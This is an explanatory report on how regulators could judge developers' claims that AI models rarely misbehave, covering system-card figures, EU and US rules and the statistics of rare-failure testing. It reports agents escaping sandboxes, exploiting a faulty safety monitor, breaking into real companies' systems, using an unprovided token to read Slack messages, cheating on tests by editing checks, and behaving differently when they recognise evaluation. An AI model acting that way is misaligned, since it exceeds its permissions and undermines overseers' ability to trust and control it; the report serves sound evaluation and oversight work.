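# What evidence regulators could accept for claims that an AI model almost never misbehaves

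## What a claim of rare misbehaviour says

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. Much of a card concerns misbehaviour, meaning outputs or actions that the developer does not want, such as helping with a weapon, falsely reporting that work is finished, or bypassing a security control. Some published rates of misbehaviour have fallen to a few percent, others to a small fraction of a percent or to zero. Governments that regulate AI have to decide what they can conclude from these numbers.

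A rare-failure claim is a statement that a model shows a named kind of misbehaviour in no more than a stated small share of cases. Much of the difficulty is in defining a "case", because these are general-purpose models that accept open-ended requests, and customers put them to many uses the developer never listed. Many also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps that can include running commands and opening files.

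The American developer Anthropic released one such model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. The company tests, among other things, whether a model stays inside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's Siren test, in which a model gets a routine task in a sandbox with a hole in it, and something that would help with the task lies outside. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that the test covers 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that it counts three things separately: reaching outside or trying to, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they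 found without justification in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5. For any one model, the rate of use, justified or not, has to fall between the other two rates. One could therefore truthfully describe much the same behaviour with a figure near 30% or near 1%.

OpenAI goes further, saying in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its model Astra "made no attempts to bypass the monitor" in one test. The monitor is Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks the unsafe ones. Each run starts just after a block. Astra may stop or look for a safer route, but it fails if it retries much the same command or exploits a badly configured checker. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites the result as 0.0% of samples. The passage quoted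 from the system card doesn't give the number of runs, so 0.0% could mean zero failures in 300 runs or in 300,000.

### Five things to fix

A claimed rate of misbehaviour means little until the developer has specified what counts as misbehaviour, what counts as one trial, the range of conditions, the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and the level of confidence in the rate.

A small change in how misbehaviour is defined can change the measured rate a lot. In the Auto-review test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, but nearly all of those failures were retries. It exploited the faulty checker in only 0.3% of runs. The definition also depends on the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. If a grader misses half the failures, the reported rate is half the true one, and readers can't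 tell this from the rate alone.

The trial is the unit that a claim counts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports one group of unwanted actions in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce a hundred in one session. If failures occurred independently in exactly 0.01% of completions, about 1% of hundred-completion sessions would contain at least one. The share would be lower if failures clustered in a few sessions. A reader who took the figure as a rate per session could underestimate the share of affected sessions by a factor of about a hundred.

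The rate of misbehaviour also depends on the range of conditions from which the trials come. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident, and watched for attacks on outsiders' software. According to OpenAI's card, these occurred in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

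The choice of denominator can change the rate by much more than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That search missed a batch of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, or one in 120 million. Both rates are calculated correctly, but only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for the first stage of the scan to pass them on for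 review. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when testers had deliberately switched the internet on, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

Test conditions may also differ from real ones because the model recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that such recognition was tied to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.

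A model's name does not settle which version a claim covers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Siren illustrates how much safeguards can matter. By 杨's account, Mythos 5 without production safeguards misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios. The rate fell to 0.1% after Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules in the model's standing instructions, added a tool for reporting holes, and had a separate check review commands before they ran. Both rates are true of "Mythos 5". Developers often test with safeguards off, as OpenAI did for Auto-review, so a regulator who wants to know how a model will behave for customers also needs the rate with safeguards on.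 Outside testers may not have had the released model either. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, tested a near-final version of Astra for three days.

The remaining part of the claim is confidence. The failure rate is the probability that one trial, drawn from the stated range of conditions, shows the misbehaviour, and a test can only estimate it from a sample. Reichherzer and colleagues study a small model that sometimes writes an insecure comparison of secret tokens, and a copy trained to do so less often. Two thousand runs of each model typically produce no failures, but that doesn't show that either rate is zero. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the two rates differ.

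In the simulated office work described in OpenAI's card, Astra caused a service disruption in 0.0% of runs without a policy telling it when to ask the user's permission, and in 0.3% of runs with the policy. Chance is the more likely explanation, though the policy could conceivably have done harm. Chance could also account for small gaps between models: in a test of 1,700 scenarios, run once each, 0.2 percentage points is three or four scenarios. Besides the observed share, a regulator needs an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence, usually 95%. When a test finds no failures, the bound depends on how many independent trials the tester ran.

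### An example claim

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model uses a login it was not given in fewer than 1 in 100,000 agent sessions. This claim is invented, but similar behaviour has been seen in testing. OpenAI used Astra to replay 54,218 of its staff's past tasks in a simulated workspace, and a monitoring model flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, the user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

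One such case in 54,218 is 1.8 in 100,000, which is over the limit in the example claim. It would not refute the claim, because even if the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, about four in ten tests of that size would show at least one case. The units also differ, since OpenAI regenerated only the last turn of each task and the claim is about whole sessions.

With its five parts filled in, the example claim might read like this:

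| Part | The example claim, filled in |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | The model signs in, or tries to, with a password, key or token that neither the user nor the operator supplied or approved for the task. Coming across one does not count. |
| Trial | One agent session, from the first instruction until the agent stops. Several such logins in one session count as one failure. |
| Range of conditions | Sessions drawn at random from three months of customers' work, with hostile users in their natural proportion. |
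| Version and safeguards | One dated release of the model, with the standing instructions, tool permissions and safeguards that customers get. |
| Confidence | The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is below 1 in 100,000. |

Some other choices would make the claim much easier to meet. A developer could leave out failed login attempts, or draw the sessions only from tasks with no stray password to find.

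Rates this low matter because models are used so heavily. If customers ran ten million agent sessions a day, a model right at the limit of the example claim would make about a hundred unauthorised logins a day. A tester who ran a thousand sessions of that model would have a 99% chance of seeing none.

### Ordinary use, attack and capability

The example claim is about ordinary use, so its failure rate is an average over what customers ask for. The replay of staff tasks is an attempt to estimate that kind of rate, although OpenAI cautions that it is a better guide to risk inside the company than outside.

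A rate under deliberate attack is a different quantity, because the attacker picks inputs for their effect and keeps trying. Red teams, which are people or programs that search for conditions under which a model misbehaves, do the same. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the agent reads. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance would be lower with one attempt and probably higher with a hundred, so a claim about attacks has to include the number of attempts. Some claims about attacks include no rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals). The strength of that evidence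 depends on how thorough the search was.

Developers also claim that a model lacks a harmful capability. In the Opus 5.5 card, for example, Anthropic reports no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities in cybersecurity. Such a claim, if true, gives more assurance than a low rate of misbehaviour, because a model that cannot do something will not do it for a customer or an attacker. But good behaviour is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability, so testers have to get its best effort. For one test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training.

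A low rate in one test also doesn't mean that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI classes Astra's cyber capability as Critical, its term for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Yet the same model did not attack either of the two services that OpenAI had planted as bait in a set of very hard hacking problems. OpenAI calls this limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's finding of 60 failures in 499 samples supports that assessment. Because the model has the capability, safety depends on how often it uses it without permission and on what the safeguards stop.

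### What a developer might offer as evidence

Tests that count failures, such as Siren, are the most familiar kind of evidence. Where failures are too rare to count, statisticians can estimate their rate indirectly. Reichherzer and colleagues, for example, make a failure artificially common and then work back to its real rate. A regulator might also receive reports from outside red teams, or results on held-out tests, which are kept from the developer so that nobody can have trained or selected the model on them. OpenAI uses "held-out" more loosely. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from a "held-out attacker", an attacking program it had kept out of Astra's training data. This is a useful check on whether the training carries over to new attacks, but the developer still chooses the test.

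Records of what the model did in actual use are another kind of evidence. Their value depends on how well someone searched them; Anthropic's first scan, for example, missed an incident.

Finally, a developer can submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) largely takes this form. Its chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Test counts can provide evidence about the capabilities claim, but a regulator would have to judge whether the threat modelling is sufficient by assessing the reasoning behind it.

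## What current AI rules ask developers to show

As of December 2026, a developer who made the example claim to a regulator would be offering more than the law requires. The main AI rules require developers to test their models, assess the risks and disclose what they found, but mostly let them decide how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, whose capabilities could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives the trigger for the extra duties as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate such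 models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", deliberately try to provoke failures (adversarial testing), and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act, allows this testing to be internal or external. These are procedural requirements, and Article 55 sets no score that a model has to reach.

Most of the detail comes from a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It sets out how a developer can demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

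A signatory's evaluations have to be accurate for the setting tested, informative about behaviour outside it, and repeatable by others. The code gives examples of how to show this, including large enough samples, measures of statistical power (the chance that a test would detect a fault of a given size), and a record of how the test environment differs from real use. It sets no minimum sample size. A signatory must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, every result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how it ran and scored each test. If OpenAI's 0.0% in the Auto-review test bears on such a risk, OpenAI ought to tell the Office how many runs produced that figure. The signatory also has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the Office can ask for more. Five transcripts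 can show an official what a test looks like, but they are too few to help assess a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

The code does require one result, that a model's systemic risks be acceptable before a signatory releases it. But the signatory writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, and it may also consider how inclined the model is to do it. It must estimate the probability of harm, but "unlikely" is an allowed answer. It must also justify its criteria and leave a safety margin for flawed tests and failing safeguards. A signatory might not have to address the example claim at all, because an agent that borrows a login to read some messages poses a systemic risk only if the same tendency could lead to something much larger, such as people losing control of the model.

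Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially. A signatory can skip this if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that the code lets it treat as safe. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, although that may not have been an evaluation the code requires.

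Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office run its own evaluation to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance.

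The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out practical details, some of which are well suited to studying rare failures. The Commission can require a minimum throughput, without which a test of several hundred thousand sessions might take months. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer does not learn the test questions. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement. The Commission could therefore check the example claim itself in principle, but in practice it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

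The first formal proceedings may be about incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models got into real companies' systems. So far the Commission has confirmed only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies. Lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The dispute would then be about the companies' procedures.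 A low incident rate would not in itself be a defence, because the Act sets no limit to compare it with.

### The United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but some states have acted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is mainly a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that it leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. One aim is to produce evidence for later laws, since acting too early could entrench ineffective ones. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Under this approach, companies largely decide what counts as safe enough.

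In June 2026, a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice. For example, the Commerce Department used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply a numerical limit.

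Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the idea was received coolly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning a company shaping the rules to its own advantage, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

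Sacks had made a more specific objection in October to a draft bill written by Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and Sacks expects that threshold to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. These objections concern who would write the rules and whom they would cover, not whether outside testing would produce better evidence.

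| Rule or proposal | What it mainly demands | Acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Procedure: evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction | None |
| EU code of practice | Procedure and disclosure, plus a result that the developer defines | None; developers set their own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of the developer's own practices and evidence | None |
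| New York and Illinois laws | Much the same as SB 53 | Probably none |
| Federal framework of June 2026 | Early access to models | Not public |
| Amodei's proposal | Procedure, backed by a power to block training | None among its main points |

Levy and Perl, two researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concluded in April 2026 that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They looked at the EU, China, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the voluntary guidance of NIST, the American standards agency, but not at the state laws. Their conclusion also holds for SB 53, and probably for the two laws modelled on it. It needs one qualification for the EU code, which requires measurable tiers, so numerical limits may well exist, but each developer picks its own.

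### A two-stage proposal

Levy and Perl propose a two-step decision. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs, ε, over which that limit has to hold. They treat the choice of δ as a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, and say that engineers cannot derive it and developers should not make it for themselves. Second, a statistical test puts an upper bound on the model's failure rate without using information about its internals. The model gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than δ.

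The test uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which suit models that sort inputs into categories. RoMA starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many copies slightly altered by random glare or noise. For each copy, it records the highest score the model gave to any wrong category. If those scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), sometimes after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong category's score would cross the threshold for failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of inputs and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

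That margin is √(ln(1/α) / 2n), where n is the number of inputs and α is the accepted chance of error, so it shrinks slowly as n grows. Levy and Perl take δ = 10⁻⁹ from aviation and note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. At 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, even if the average estimated failure rate is zero. For the example claim, it requires about 15 billion sessions at 95% confidence. Choosing a different formula could fix this problem, because other bounds need far fewer trials when failures are rare.

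The assumptions about inputs are harder to avoid. RoMA's altered copies represent random variation in ordinary use, so the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar inputs. The random sample can miss failures that occur only in a narrow range of inputs. The bell curve must also fit the data far out in the tail, where the failures are and where a test may have no observations.

None of the demonstrations certifies a general-purpose model. In one, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answers for a 300-neuron network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The main case study, an emergency braking system for cars, is a worked outline with no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl also cite tests of language models on text with random typing errors. The scores often failed to fit the bell curve, which voids the formal guarantee, but the estimates were close. In one case, the estimated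 share of altered inputs handled correctly was 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points would be excellent for most purposes, but it is 170 times the limit in the example claim.

Agent sessions pose a further difficulty for RoMA because they have no short list of categories with a score for each. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. But the first stage of their proposal doesn't depend on RoMA, so an authority could set a failure rate and a range of sessions for an agent, and accept some other test.

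### Should the law contain a number?

The main advantage of a legal limit is that the developer no longer chooses the pass mark. Under the EU code, a company whose model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 sessions can adopt criteria that make this rate acceptable, provided it can justify them. If the limit is public, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test and check whether it passes. Levy and Perl add that setting a limit makes people argue openly about how much failure they will tolerate, which a developer would otherwise decide in the design without discussion.

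Their precedent is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

The figure applies to the whole function. For the software inside it, the aviation standard DO-178 relies on a traceable development process. Aviation experts also reached the figure through decades of debate. Levy and Perl concede that many new uses of AI have no accident record or consensus to draw on.

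A limit also depends heavily on how its terms are defined. Anthropic's two counts of its incidents, one in 47,000 transcripts and one in 120 million, fall on either side of a one-in-a-million limit. A law would have to specify all five parts of the claim for each kind of misbehaviour, and general-purpose models can misbehave in many ways. It would also need different limits for different harms, since reading a colleague's messages is less serious than shutting down a hospital's computers. A fixed rate per session permits more failures every year if use keeps growing.

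Numbers written into statutes also become outdated. Sacks's October post opened by asking whether 10²⁵ operations is still the frontier, and the AI Act relies on the same figure. As agents take on longer tasks and get access to more important systems, a failure rate set in law could similarly go out of date.

Most of these objections are to putting a single number in a statute. They are weaker against a limit that covers one named misbehaviour in one kind of use and that a regulator can revise. Such a limit is closer to the technical standards that Levy and Perl have in mind. The objections barely apply to a smaller change, which would require a developer who reports a low rate to commit to a limit before testing and then disclose the number of trials and the upper bound. The EU code does not require this, because it treats sample size as one of several optional ways to show that a test is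 sound.

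## How many clean tests a low failure rate requires

A developer who commits to a limit before testing can also work out how many trials the test needs. Suppose a model has probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails in 1% of trials would have no failures in ten trials about 90% of the time, and none in 300 trials about 5% of the time.

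To rule out a failure rate of p at 95% confidence, a tester needs so many trials that a model failing that often would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result. That means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Equivalently, if n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

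The exact formula gives 299 trials for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. For the example claim, the developer needs 299,572 agent sessions without one unauthorised login.

Levy and Perl's formula would require 50,000 times as many sessions because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for results as variable as coin tosses. Results that are nearly all the same vary much less. Even 299,572 sessions is more than developers usually run. If OpenAI had found no unauthorised logins in its 54,218 replayed tasks, the upper bound on the rate of such logins would have been about 1 in 18,000. A clean run through the 1,700 scenarios of Anthropic's Siren test would give an upper bound of about 1 in 570.

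"95% confidence" means that if a regulator gave this test to many models whose failure rates were exactly at the limit, about one in twenty would pass. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on what the regulator had reason to believe before the test.

### When a failure turns up

A tester who sees one failure can still support the claim, but needs more tests to do so. The upper bound is now the p at which the chance of seeing at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, falls to 5%. This raises the bound from about 3.0/n to about 4.7/n. With two failures, it is about 6.3/n.

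| Limit to be shown | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the example claim) | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

The zero-failure test requires the fewest sessions, but a model that satisfies the claim can easily fail it. A model that fails in 1 in 200,000 sessions, half the rate the example claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299,572 sessions without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

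A longer test is fairer to a model that fails half as often as the limit allows. With about 1.9 million sessions and up to 12 failures allowed, that model would have slightly over an 80% chance of passing, while a model right at the limit would still have only a 5% chance. Twelve failures in 1.9 million sessions support the example claim as well as none in 299,572, so a regulator has no statistical reason to insist on zero failures.

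### An audit of eight public test suites

Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, compared eight public test suites with these requirements in July 2026. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. If a model responded harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts, it would have a 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%, chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench. The chance would be 73.1% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 12.2% on the largest suite, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench.

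These figures depend only on the size of each suite and an assumed failure rate, so they are easy to check but don't measure how any actual model behaves. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

Kaur uses the audit partly to defend safety benchmarks against people who think they are worthless. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to provide the 299 trials required at a failure rate of 1%. That defence is fair for common failures, but the largest suite is about 140 times too small for the example claim. A clean AdvBench result supports an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the failure rate, and only for prompts like those in AdvBench.

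Regulators can also judge a clean result by how much it should change their beliefs. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model fails on 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. A clean AdvBench result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so the regulator should reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, that probability should fall to about 7%.

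Kaur also concludes that below a certain failure rate, no feasible benchmark can provide useful evidence of safety. That rate depends on how many trials the budget allows. If the limit is 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even double the odds in favour of the safer of two such rates once the higher one is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues ran their small model a few hundred thousand times, but for agents that work for hours, a limit of 100,000 sessions may already be optimistic.

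Comparing two models' failure rates takes more trials than putting an upper bound on one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. In Kaur's simulation, a comparison using AdvBench would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time. A suite large enough to show that a model fails on less than 1% of its prompts can therefore be much too small to show that the model is better than its predecessor.

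Published claims that a model lacks a capability have the same problem. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied exact tests to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered, meaning that they had too little chance of establishing the policy claims that accompanied them. A test with fewer than 299 trials has no chance of showing at 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, even with a perfect result.

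Developers do not always publish enough for anyone to check their results. Kaur looked at nine system cards and technical reports dated from 2023 to May 2025 and found just one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. Some newer cards do better. OpenAI's card for Astra, for instance, gives exact counts for AISI's hacking tests.

### Related trials count for less

The one complete result in Kaur's review came from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. Five responses to the same prompt are not five independent trials. Prompts that a tester writes by filling in a template or rewording an original are not independent either, though this is less obvious.

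Statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the related ones. If prompts come in families of m, and failures within a family have a correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 prompts in a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent ones. For a rare failure, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one prompt in a family causes a failure, each of the others has roughly a 10% chance of causing one too.

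For the example claim, the divisor raises the requirement from 299,572 sessions to just over a million, which is probably too pessimistic. The formula comes from an approximation of how much an average varies, and Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. With the same family size and correlation, that model requires about 607,000 sessions.

A clean test has no failures, so it cannot show how failures cluster, and neither calculation solves this problem. The developer has to take the correlation between failures from another source, such as an older model that failed more often, or assume a high value. Testing more distinct tasks and repeating each one less is better because it avoids the problem.

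Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worried for decades that failures may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a sudden change in road conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, which makes further failures more likely. Similarly, an AI agent's early mistake could stay in its notes and mislead it in later sessions.

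Salako and Zhao start from the few things an assessor can justify believing before a test, such as 90% confidence that the software meets its design target, and then find the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with them. They find that when an assessor doubts that trials are independent, a clean test can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with a few failures. This is probably because a clean test could be a lucky streak, whereas scattered failures are evidence that the trials do not all succeed or fail together. They also find that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the software.

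### Graders miss failures and raise false alarms

A grader that misses failures also weakens a clean result. The number of sessions required for the example claim rises to about 374,000 if the grader catches 80% of failures, and to about 599,000 if it catches half.

If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions, it would raise about 300 false alarms in 299,572 sessions, while a model right at the limit would produce about three real failures. People can read the flagged sessions and throw out the false alarms, but this review will not find failures the grader missed.

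A statistical correction can replace some of this reading. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a small set of outputs and use it to estimate the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate. If the limit on real failures is α, a model right at the limit should be flagged at a rate of

false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × α

The grader then marks a much larger set on its own. The model passes if the share it flags is below this figure by a margin that covers the uncertainty in all three estimates. With this correction, people can label, say, 100 outputs and leave 10,000 to the grader.

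Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a limit of 25%, but it is impractical for very low limits. With a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the grader would flag 0.1000% of sessions from a model that never fails and 0.1008% from a model at the limit of the example claim. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell these two rates apart would take more than 40 million human labels. Having people read every flagged session would take far less work at such low limits.

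The tester also has to measure the grader's catch rate on known failures. If the grader catches all of ten known failures, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is at least 95%, the tester would need the grader to catch 59 out of 59. The model under test is unlikely to produce that many failures, so the tester has to get them from a worse model or stage them.

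How well graders detect a failure depends on how clear-cut it is. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, studied programming tasks on which an agent could cheat, for example by editing the files used to check its work. They compared graders with human review and found that a language model was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating. Because both human and model graders can be unreliable, Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, builds opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

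The example claim would suit this approach. A tester could leave a password where the model could find it and have the server record every attempt to use it. This would catch almost every misuse of that password, but it would miss any logins the tester had not thought of.

Reading logs closely can reveal far more cheating than a routine audit. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports individual audits of 1,518 runs of hacking exercises by 22 models. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark. Kouremetis counts only successful runs, and his figure falls to about 15% as a share of all runs. The two audits also covered different models, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from stricter grading.

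### Many kinds of misbehaviour at once

Regulators will usually want to know about more than one kind of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer tests for 20 kinds, and the model's failure rate is exactly at the limit for each. Each test then has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply to capability tests. It divides the 5% equally among the 20 tests, leaving 0.25% for each. Since ln(0.0025) is exactly twice ln(0.05), each kind of misbehaviour needs twice as many trials, or about 599,000 sessions for the limit in the example claim. The other remedy, the Simes correction, can be less strict when several tests give strong results.

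The developer does not have to run 20 separate sets of sessions, because a grader can check each session for all 20 kinds of misbehavior. The correction for multiple tests may not be necessary either. If the regulator approves a model only when it passes all 20 tests, a model that is over the limit on any one of them has at most a 5% chance of approval. The correction matters when people will rely on individual results, for example if a developer publishes a table of results and advertises the best one.

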